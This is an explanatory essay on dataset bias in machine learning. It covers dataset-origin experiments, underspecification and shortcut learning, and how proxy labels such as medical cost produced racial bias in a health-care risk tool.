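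Any of these choices may be reasonable, and the designers could hardly avoid making one under each heading. (The labels can also be wrong, or measure the wrong thing, which is a separate problem.) Developers of language models make similar choices about text from the web. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) describes rules that discard very short texts and rules that discard any text with a curly bracket, because curly brackets suggest computer code. The curly-bracket rule presumably also removes some good tutorials.

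### The first dataset-origin experiment

If several datasets were all fair samples of the same world, it should be hard to tell which one an example came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested this with twelve photograph collections then used in computer vision research. They trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. On new images, the best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training examples.

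This was partly expected, because some collections concentrated on streets or landscapes and others on single objects. So Torralba and Efros cut out only the cars from five of the collections and ran the test again. The classifier identified the source of 61% of the cars, while guessing would have been right for 20%. One collection showed cars mostly from the side, and another had many racing cars.

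They also measured how these differences affect a model in use. They trained a model on each of six collections to pick out images containing a car, then tested every model on all six. Their score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a model ranks images with a car above images without one. The models averaged 53.4 on their own collections and 27.5 on the others. Differences in difficulty between collections can't explain this gap, because each collection counts equally as a test set in both averages.

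The size of the drop varied widely. A model trained on Caltech-101, a collection of tidy pictures of single objects, fell from 96.9 to an average of 26.7. But a model trained on a broad dataset could sometimes do as well as one trained on the collection used for the test. The model trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, scored 36.0 on images from another collection, PASCAL VOC, where the model trained on PASCAL VOC itself scored 35.2.

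Torralba and Efros suggest four causes. Collectors prefer certain kinds of image, photographers take pictures of an object in similar ways, and annotators disagree about what to call things. The fourth cause, which gets less attention, is the choice of images that don't show the object. A model learns what a car is partly from pictures without cars, and a collection has room for only a few of the countless things that are not cars. When the researchers drew the car-free test images from all six collections, car detectors trained on three of them lost between 16% and 20% of their score. In another of their examples, every boat in the data is on water and no picture shows water without a boat, so a model can succeed by looking for water.

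Torralba and Efros also calculated exchange rates between datasets. On PASCAL's test, one car from the LabelMe dataset was worth 0.26 of a car from PASCAL, so matching the benefit of ten times PASCAL's 1,250 cars would take about 50,000 cars from LabelMe. All the rates between different datasets were below 1. They judged the value of such datasets for training real-world systems to be "better than nothing, but not by much".

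They admit that none of this measures how much a dataset differs from the world. To measure that, they would need a fair sample of the world, and any sample they collected could be biased too.

### The experiment on web-scale collections

Over the next decade, researchers built far larger collections, partly to reduce these biases. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the origin test on three of them: YFCC, with 100 million photographs from Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from the internet; and DataComp, with a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A neural network trained on a million images from each correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same test, though they could browse labelled examples for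 as long as they liked.

To check that the network had found real differences, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets. When the sets were small, a network could memorise which image belonged to which set, but it did no better than chance on new images.

Text gives a similar result. Mansour and Heckel tested whether a small language model could identify which of three large collections of web text a passage came from. The collections, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, were all extracted from Common Crawl with similar cleaning steps. The model identified the correct source 74.8% of the time, again against 33.3% for guessing. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, the model reached 88%, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%.

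Mansour and Heckel then removed one kind of information at a time to find the cause. When they stripped out line breaks, lists and other formatting, accuracy on the same pair fell from about 87% to 72%. When they kept only the count of each word, it fell to 63%, still better than chance. Formatting, vocabulary and subject matter all seem to contribute, and small decisions about how to clean the data affect all three.

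### Content or image size

The result of 84.7% is less alarming if the network relied mostly on trivial cues. To test this, Liu and He blurred the images, changed the colours, added noise and reduced the resolution. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, a network trained on the altered images was right 68.4% of the time. They concluded that it was using more than low-level traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute this in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. Images in the three collections tend to have different original sizes, and resizing them to one standard size leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. The researchers generated 1,000 meaningless patterns at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained on the origin test. The networks assigned between 75% and 83% of the patterns to DataComp. Other networks, trained only on the difference between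 each image and a shrunken and restored copy of it, identified the source 88% to 89% of the time, which is better than networks did with the images themselves.

As an alternative, Saleknia and Sabokrou used a network trained without dataset labels to describe each image, then had a program sort the images into three groups by similarity. Even when the groups were matched to the datasets as well as possible, only 46.95% of the images were in the right group. The same procedure correctly grouped 81.8% of the images in a standard collection of ten kinds of object, so it can find differences in content when they are large.

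A program that sorts images into three groups may miss narrower differences between collections, because it finds only the broadest divisions, such as people, products and landscapes. Two collections could differ a great deal in how often they show wheelchairs, and the groups would hardly change.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) also avoided this problem, by having a model caption each image and training a classifier on the captions alone. This removes nearly all trace of the original image size. The classifier was right 63.8% of the time with one-sentence captions and 66.1% with longer ones. YFCC had more outdoor scenes, and DataComp had more digital graphics. Saleknia and Sabokrou found much the same differences among the images that their program grouped correctly. The content of the three collections therefore seems to differ, but by less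 than the 84.7% accuracy suggests.

Superficial traces may still matter in some uses. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* repeats the origin test on chest X-rays, and its networks relied mainly on pixel brightness and texture and very little on anatomy.

According to a 2025 paper, if a disease appears in the training data with only a narrow range of brightness and texture, a model may miss it in patients whose X-rays look different.

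### Whether scale cures dataset bias

A very large dataset solves some of these problems because it makes random error tiny and rare cases numerous. If one in 10,000 images on the web is of a certain kind, a random sample of a billion would contain about 100,000 of them, which is plenty for training and testing. But a filter that discards 99% of those images leaves only 1,000, and one that discards them all leaves none, however large the collection.

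Filters of this kind are common because nobody can check a billion images by hand. DataComp and LAION, both collected from Common Crawl, used a model called CLIP to keep images that fit their captions. Both are therefore likely to contain few images that CLIP matches badly to their captions.

Liu and He also tested whether models now transfer better between collections. They trained a network on each of six collections, using a task that needs no labels, and measured its loss (lower is better) on all six. On each collection, the network trained on it had the lowest loss. On DataComp's images, the loss was 1.77 for the network trained on DataComp, 1.79 for the one trained on LAION and 2.67 for the one trained on YFCC. The near-tie between DataComp and LAION could mean that both cover the world well, or equally that they have the same gaps, since they share a source and a filtering method.

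Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model on each of seven text collections and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on C4 and 54.8 on another collection, DCLM-Baseline, compared with 32.3 for the model trained on DCLM-Baseline. An eighth model, trained on an equal mixture of all seven collections, ranked second on each collection and first on two separate benchmarks. It was trained on the same amount of text as the others, so its advantage came from variety. Liu and He got a similar result with images. The model trained on an equal mixture of their six collections had the lowest average loss for the same total number of images.

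These models were small, and the gaps might be narrower for much larger ones. However, there is some evidence that more training does not erase the traces. Mansour and Heckel generated text with three published models, each trained on a single collection of between 350 billion and 2.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A classifier trained only on the original collections correctly identified the source of 89.15% of the generated texts, compared with 89.76% of the original texts.

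Collecting more data reduces random error and adds examples of rare cases that get past the filters, but it does not remove errors that come from the source and the filters. For those errors, the experiments favour adding data from different sources over adding more from the same ones.

### Recognisable origins and actual harm

Even if all these accuracies are correct, they may not indicate a problem. A classifier can tell computer code from encyclopedia articles almost perfectly, and nobody considers this a fault in either. Mansour and Heckel report 98.25% accuracy on a set of six sources that includes both. If two photograph collections differ only in image size, and a model's users resize every image anyway, the difference may do no harm.

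The test can also miss harm that exists, because chance accuracy shows at most that the datasets are alike, and they may share the same faults. Liu and He's three random parts of YFCC were indistinguishable, but all three consisted of photographs that people chose to put on Flickr. A model trained on any of them would learn little about things that Flickr's users don't photograph, and the origin test would not detect this gap.

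Evidence of harm has to come from the place where people use the system. The car experiment of 2011 is closer to this than the origin test, because it measured performance on the task itself. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious case from hospitals. Outside researchers checked the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. They found that it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

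These figures don't show how much of the failure came from the training sample, and the same paper mentions another warning system that worked at a second location. But it also notes that developers usually build such models for a population, task or environment other than the buyer's, so a buyer can't rely on the vendor's performance figures. A small local check would reveal a failure this large. If a hospital checked 30 of its own sepsis patients, picked at random, its estimate of the share the program misses would typically be off by about 9 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a program that misses two-thirds of patients from one that misses a fifth.

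## When the data fit several different rules

A hospital that tests a vendor's model on 30 of its own patients may find a fault that never appeared in the vendor's tests. Often this is because the vendor's patients were different. But it can also be because training could have produced many models that did equally well on the vendor's patients, so the vendor couldn't use its tests to tell the good ones from the bad.

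D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat this as a separate cause of failure. They define a pipeline as a class of models, a training procedure, a set of training data and a test on held-back examples from the same source. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on that test. This matters only if those models behave differently in use. The finished product's behaviour then depends on choices that the designers made for convenience or didn't know they were making. One such choice is the random seed, a number that determines a neural network's random starting values.

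### Cows on grass

Suppose designers want a program that recognises cows. They have 500 photographs of cows on grass and 500 of other animals, none of which are on grass. The rule "it's a cow if it's shaped like a cow" gets all 1,000 right, and so does the rule "it's a cow if there is grass". Both rules also get every held-back photograph right. But when tested on 100 photographs of cows on a beach, the shape rule gets them all right and the grass rule gets them all wrong.

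A larger test from the same source wouldn't have helped much. If two rules give different answers on a fraction $q$ of the source's photographs, their accuracies on that source can't differ by more than $q$, and a random test of $n$ photographs has a probability of $1-(1-q)^n$ of including at least one on which they disagree. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a cow off grass or another animal on grass, a test of 1,000 photographs has a 9.5% chance of including at least one. If the source has no such photographs, as in the designers' collection, no test drawn from it can distinguish the rules.

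Real image software has made this mistake. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), one system's top labels for a cow in an Alpine pasture include "cow" and "pasture", but its labels for a cow at the seaside are "no person", "mammal", "water", "beach" and "two". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions the opposite error, in which a network labels a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

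The researchers also built a very small example. A network learned to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit the images, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned the position rule, and when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing. A convolutional network, which treats every position alike, could not have used that rule. The designers' choice of network can therefore exclude a rule that fits the data.

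D'Amour and colleagues show that underspecification can occur even in a standard epidemic model with only two adjustable numbers, the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of $\beta-1/D$. This rate is 0.2 both when $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ and when $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. Both pairs of values therefore fit the first weeks of case counts equally well, but under the model's equations, about 30% of the population are infected at the peak with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second. In the researchers' simulations, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting program started. A study of how long patients stay infectious could provide the information missing from early case counts.

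### When the objective favours the shortcut

Suppose instead that in 50 of the 500 cow photographs, fog hides the animal but not the grass in front of it, and the farmer who took them has labelled them "cow". The shape rule now gets 950 of the 1,000 photographs right, while the grass rule still gets all of them. An objective that counts errors will therefore rank the grass rule above the shape rule, which is the one the designers want. Adding more photographs of this kind won't change the ranking.

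D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, to distinguish it from underspecification. A real example, from an earlier study they cite, is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink. Doctors had marked the skin around spots they judged to be cancerous, and they may have used information that wasn't in the photograph. If so, a model has to use the ink to predict the labels as well as possible. The ink is missing when a clinic runs the program before a doctor has marked the skin.

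Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for both situations. A shortcut is a rule that does well on tests from the same source as the training data but fails on different data where the intended rule would succeed. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at hospitals it had not seen. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Researchers call the link between token and disease a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but not where people will use the program.

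The two cases need different repairs. If two rules fit the data equally well, the designers can exclude the bad one without losing any accuracy. In the foggy collection, however, a program that ignores the background scores five percentage points lower on the designers' own test, and someone has to decide that the loss is worth it.

### Retraining with a different random seed

If the objective favours a shortcut, every copy of a model should show the same fault, but if several rules satisfy the objective equally well, copies that differ only in their random seed may behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by training the same model many times, changing as little as possible between runs. They confirmed that the copies did about equally well on ordinary held-back data, then gave the copies stress tests, each of which checks a particular behaviour that the ordinary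 test does not.

They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, changing only the random seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. One copy might get 15% of the pixelated images right and another 24%, and this difference could not reliably be predicted from their scores on ordinary photographs. The copies varied much less on other stress tests. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

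The same figures suggest that the seed was a minor part of the problem. The average copy lost 56 points on pixelated images, and even a copy two standard deviations above the average lost 51. Most of the drop must come from something all the copies shared, such as the photographs or the network's design. D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing only the seed underestimates the problem, because designers make many other arbitrary choices. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure how much those choices would add.

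The researchers trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease. The copies differed only in the random values set at the start of the last stage of training. The stress test used images from a type of camera not in the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these images than on the standard test, and the stress test's smaller size (287 images against 3,712) did not seem to explain the difference. Two of the copies gave about equally trustworthy risk estimates for each of the four camera types in the training data, but differed markedly on the new one.

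A similar experiment on photographs of skin conditions is less convincing. For each of four skin types, the researchers tested whether accuracy varied between copies by more than chance, and they found some evidence that it did for one type ($p=0.03$). Four independent tests would give at least one result that low about 11% of the time even if accuracy varied only by chance. The researchers call the result exploratory, which seems right.

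The health-record experiment used models that predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, trained on the records of US veterans. Doctors diagnose this condition from creatinine, a substance in the blood. Most patients have it measured in a routine morning panel, while patients who worry the staff have extra tests at other times. A model can therefore estimate risk partly from when a test took place and which other tests came with it, but these testing habits may differ at another hospital. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three types of network, and all had similar accuracy. Then they shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Accuracy fell and varied more between versions. Some of that variation could come from the type of network, but two versions that differed only in their seed also reacted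 very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one were at different moments in the patients' records from those that changed in the other. A version trained without any time stamps predicted just as well on the ordinary test.

In a language example, D'Amour and colleagues used the model BERT to build 100 versions of a system that judges how similar two sentences are. The versions differed only in their random seeds, and the correlation between their scores and human judgements ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers also measured how strongly each version linked professions to men or women. The correlation between this measure and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A company that trained one version and tested only its accuracy would not have known where in this range its product fell.

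Copies that behave alike don't prove that only one rule fits. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, made images out of four tiles, showing a handwritten 0 or 1, a house number 0 or 1, a pullover or a coat, and a car or a truck. In training, all four tiles matched the label, so a network could rely on any of them. In each of four tests, only one tile still matched. With standard training, the best of eight networks got 99.8% when that tile was the handwritten digit and about 50%, the rate for guessing, when it was any of the others. Someone who compared the eight networks would have seen perfect agreement and no trace of the three other rules. (The tie was not quite exact for these small networks. Even when trained on images in which only the clothes matched the label, they reached just 81%.)

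To find the other rules, Teney and colleagues trained several networks together and penalised any two that reacted to the same changes in the image. They computed the gradient of each network's output, a list of how much the output changes with each pixel. The penalty was the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. This penalty alone produced networks that relied on a few isolated pixels, so the researchers added a second one that restricted the networks to the kinds of variation found in real images. After further training and recombination, they had a network for each test that did almost as well as one trained for that test, but they needed the test images to know which network to pick.

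### Why ordinary accuracy cannot pick the right model

Ordinary accuracy is an average over situations like those in the training data. By itself it doesn't show how a model behaves in other situations, so anyone who uses it to choose a model for a new hospital is assuming that it is related to how the model will behave there.

Teney and colleagues studied models that classify microscope images as tumour or normal tissue. The models' accuracy on images from the training hospitals was not correlated with their accuracy on images from new hospitals. The model that did best at one group of new hospitals was typically not the best at another.

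Miller and colleagues, whom Teney and colleagues cite as an opposing view, report a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and on unfamiliar data, which seems to contradict this. The two findings are compatible if they concern different comparisons. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, and it beat ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs (86.2% against 75.9%) and on every stress test they list. So ordinary accuracy may well be a good guide when one model is clearly stronger than another. It doesn't help in choosing between models with almost the same score, and the copies of the larger network still performed differently from one another on some stress tests.

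A few labelled examples from the place where a model will be used can help a great deal. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the images from the new hospitals, fewer than 1,000, and found that the models' accuracy on this sample correlated at 0.9987 with their overall accuracy at those hospitals. A buyer could use such a sample to choose between models, provided the hospital's scanners and patients don't change afterwards.

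All these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks that are small by 2026 standards, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates of how often current large models fail. The reasoning about rules that fit the data equally well applies to models of any size, though a larger and more varied dataset will rule out some of them. Researchers still use the old photographs to study the problem. In *WildIng* (2026), they train a model to recognise wildlife in pictures from the Serengeti, then test it on the *Terra Incognita* pictures from the American southwest. That test introduces both new scenery and new species, so the researchers also train and test within each collection separately to see how the model does without either difficulty.

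### Clinicians' expectations in a cancer model

Designers can sometimes exclude bad rules by asking people who know the subject. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using a model that predicts whether a man will be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. They had records of 85,432 patients, with 23 features for each. They used XGBoost, a common type of model that adds up the results of many small decision trees.

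The model was trained on about 68,000 of the patients. Doctors expect a more advanced tumour to lower the chance of survival if everything else stays the same, but the model's predicted survival went up at some stages and down at others. It also went up and down as the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that tends to rise with the disease, increased. This happened even in ranges where the data were plentiful.

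Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians on how an increase in each feature would affect survival if the other features stayed fixed. After further discussion of the features on which a majority agreed, they settled on nine, including age, tumour stage and PSA, for which an increase should only lower the predicted survival. They then trained a version of the model that could not violate these nine expectations.

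The constrained and unconstrained versions were equally accurate. Given one patient who survived and one who didn't, each ranked the pair correctly 77% of the time. The researchers repeated the comparison with 18 training set sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, using 300 random draws of each size. The constrained version was more accurate with 100 or 200 patients, but there was no difference in accuracy at larger sizes. The difference between the two versions' predictions for individual patients shrank as the training sets grew, then levelled off above zero.

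When the researchers reversed all nine constraints, so that a more advanced tumour could only raise predicted survival, accuracy dropped at every size. The data therefore contain enough information to reject a badly wrong assumption. But equal accuracy shows only that these patients' records don't noticeably contradict the clinicians' nine expectations, not that the expectations are true in every detail. The same could hold for a subtler mistake that all five clinicians shared.

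The study also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained version from its predictions. Six clinicians reviewed 36 patients each. For each patient, they saw a chart for each version showing the features that had most influenced it, and chose the better prediction. They chose the constrained version 47.7% of the time, no better than chance. They chose it more often for patients on whom the versions differed more. Each additional unit of difference (the average was about 5) raised the odds by roughly a third ($p=0.031$). Vallon and colleagues take this trend as first evidence that clinicians' choices could one day be used to train such models. The overall result suggests, more modestly, that asking doctors for general expectations worked but asking them to judge single predictions mostly didn't.

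### What each remedy assumes

The nine constraints came from people, not from the records, and the other remedies also need someone to supply an assumption. A stress test on photographs of cows on beaches catches the grass rule, but designers will think of that test only if they already suspect the background. D'Amour and colleagues also found that, among copies with equal ordinary accuracy, results on different stress tests were often only weakly correlated, so passing one test is little evidence that a copy will pass another. They recommend designing tests around each application's requirements, which somebody has to write down.

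Adding data that break the correlation works well once the designers know which correlation to break. In the original cow collection, a single beach cow is enough for the shape rule to score better on the objective. In the foggy collection, where the shape rule makes 50 errors, the designers need more than 50 beach cows. Even then, if all the beach cows are brown, the data do not determine whether a white animal on sand can be a cow.

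Choosing constraints requires knowledge of the task. Teney and colleagues give the example of adding rotated copies of the training images, which trains the network to ignore orientation. This is suitable for recognizing flowers but not traffic signs, where orientation matters.

Averaging many models into an ensemble seems to avoid such judgements. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023), Ley, Tang and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the random seed. Networks with nearly the same accuracy often gave conflicting explanations of the same decision, which is a problem for a bank that must tell an applicant why it refused a loan. Averaging made the explanations more consistent.

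A majority vote can be consistent and still follow the wrong rule. Suppose 70% of random seeds lead to the grass rule and 30% to the shape rule. A single network then has a 30% chance of recognising cows on the beach, while a majority vote of 101 networks will almost always fail to. Voting helps only if most training runs find the intended rule, which the designers would have to assume or test. On the images made of four tiles, simple averaging failed completely.

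Disagreement within an ensemble can still be a useful warning. If 70 networks output "no cow" and 30 output "cow", the program can pass the photograph to a person. This works only when different seeds lead to different rules. Teney and colleagues' eight networks all relied on the handwritten digit, so they would have given no warning.

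## Target labels and tests that stand in for what is wanted

The designers of the cow program can check a label by looking at the photograph. Labels are harder to check for a program that picks out good job applicants, because personnel files don't record whether someone is "good". Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff but doesn't know how to measure that, and so predicts each applicant's sales figures instead. The program then selects applicants with high predicted sales, whether or not they are personable.

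### From an aim to a target variable

Problem formulation means turning a vague aim into a question that a program can answer by predicting some recorded quantity. To see how companies do it, one of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. The paper describes a project at one of the company's subsidiaries, given the pseudonym CarCorp. CarCorp sells car dealers the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have a poor or short credit history. Each set of details is a "lead", and CarCorp wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

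The staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, and others asked whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and took this to mean that the dealer could arrange finance for the person. Dealers have different rules about whom they finance, so the task became matching each lead with the dealer most likely to arrange finance for that person.

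But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. It had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476–525. According to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improves the chance of getting finance, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500.

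Each of these steps was reasonable, but together they changed who would benefit. A woman with a score of 480 whom one dealer would have financed is a good lead in the matching version but a bad one in the final version. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the matching version was fairer, since it would have repeated whatever prejudices the dealers already had. They report that the staff never openly discussed such effects, and that missing data and the price of buying more influenced the choice far more. The project still failed. Many leads were in the 476–525 range, which straddles the threshold, and the models did little better than chance in that range.

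This is one project at one company, though the researchers saw much the same process in several others there.

### Constructs and construct validity

Social scientists would call the quality of a lead a construct, meaning something of interest that nobody can observe directly. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists other examples, such as the toxicity of an online comment, a patient's risk of heart disease and a worker's future job performance. A measurement has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct, and reliability to the extent that it gives consistent results. A kitchen scale that always reads five grams heavy is reliable, but its readings are wrong. The paper compares poor reliability to variance and poor validity to bias.

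Testing a model on held-back data only compares its predictions with the labels, so it doesn't measure construct validity. Passi and Barocas point out that if the same process mislabelled both the training and test data, the test cannot reveal the mistakes. Suppose police arrest people in one district for offences they ignore in another. A model that predicts arrests could do very well on held-back arrest records and still give a false picture of where people commit crimes.

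### Cost in place of health need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used. The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, including the tool's inputs and scores and the patients' later costs and health.

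The tool calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The tool did not use race as a feature. Its target variable was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, which stood in for their need for care.

It predicted that label about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Someone who checked only costs would have found little sign of racial bias.

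But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients.

The reason is that health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. All the patients in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues mention other possible causes, including transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but their data don't show how much each contributes.

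A simplified example shows why better prediction would not have helped. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $1,600 per condition on Black patients. A tool that predicts cost perfectly will give the same score of $8,000 to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. Training on more patients or using a better class of models won't change this, because the tool already predicts its label without error.

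Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect on places in the programme. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above that percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on measuring illness by a count of conditions, which treats every condition as equally serious. The count also misses undiagnosed illnesses, so it will understate the gap if Black patients see doctors less often for the same symptoms.

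The manufacturer's choice of label was normal for the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, it also judged them by how accurately they predicted cost, so the comparison could not have revealed the problem.

### The effect of a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, each with a different label. They compared the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

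| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label but reasonably well on the others, so any of the three labels could have seemed acceptable. But the share of Black patients almost doubled from the first row to the last. A health system that switched to the last label would be somewhat less accurate at finding its most expensive patients. That may be a small loss because, according to the evidence, these programmes prevent medical crises but don't reduce costs overall.

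Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain ($p=0.83$). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the features and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that designers can fix this sort of bias by changing the label, without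 any new statistical technique.

### Five sources of target-variable bias

Recorded outcomes can mislead in ways other than a poor choice of label. Guerdan and colleagues define target-variable bias as any systematic difference between the outcome decision-makers care about and the one in the data, and they identify five sources of it. Suppose a school offers extra tuition and trains a model on past pupils' records to predict which pupils will fail without it.

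| Source | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the construct | Exam marks understate how much anxious pupils know |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcomes | Tuition helped weak pupils to pass, so pupils like them seem safe |
| Selective labels | The records contain each person's outcome under only one decision | Nobody knows how a tutored pupil would have done without tuition |
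| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on people's characteristics | Teachers gave tuition mostly to younger pupils, so there are few records of younger pupils without it |
| Confounding | Something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome | Teachers chose pupils with trouble at home, which also lowers marks |

Outcome measurement error can affect any predictive model, but the other four arise only where a decision can change the outcome. A program that estimates the calories in a photographed meal doesn't have them, because the meal contains the same number of calories whatever the program predicts.

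The sources of bias also combine. If the teachers had chosen pupils only by age and earlier marks, a statistician could compare tutored and untutored pupils who matched on both. But the teachers also considered trouble at home, which isn't in the records, so that comparison would still mislead. If the school had allotted places by lottery, the teachers' private knowledge wouldn't have affected who got tuition. But schools don't usually allot help that way, and a hospital could hardly do so with urgent treatment.

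### Outcomes under other conditions

Obermeyer and colleagues could repair much of the health-care tool because the hospital already had better labels in its records. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) argues that in medicine the right label often doesn't exist.

Tal's main example is a 1990s project in which Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, helped develop models to advise hospitals which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. He trained a neural network to predict which patients would die. Given a random patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as higher risk 86% of the time. But another algorithm, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

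Doctors could explain the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. They knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die on an ordinary ward, compared with 10% of those without it, and that intensive care lowers the death rate for asthma patients to 5%. The hospital's records then show death rates of 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. A model that predicts these rates correctly will rank the asthma patients as safer, and a hospital that follows this ranking will send them home.

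The doctors wanted to know a patient's risk of death if every patient got the same care, but the labels recorded deaths under the care patients actually got. This mismatch existed even though the death counts were correct and death was closely related to what the doctors cared about. Tal calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias. It occurs when the definition decision-makers have in mind for a target variable differs from what even perfectly recorded labels would capture.

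Tal distinguishes target specification bias from proxy bias, in which the label is a different kind of thing from the target, such as cost used in place of illness. Designers can often cure proxy bias by choosing a better label. Target specification bias is the broader category, and it can remain even when the label and target are the same kind of thing. The hospital has no record of the deaths that would have occurred under equal care, and it could have created one only by withholding intensive care from people who needed it. More data from the same hospital wouldn't help, since its doctors would go on treating asthma patients differently.

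The remedy is to estimate what would have happened, which requires assumptions about how the hospital treats its patients. Tal suggests making a model's rules readable, so that a doctor can spot absurd ones, and using statistical methods that separate causes from correlations. Someone must also decide what "all other things being equal" should include. For example, Tal remarks that it makes little sense to choose a child's asthma treatment by asking what diagnosis the child would have received as an adult. Patients, doctors and insurers may want different definitions.

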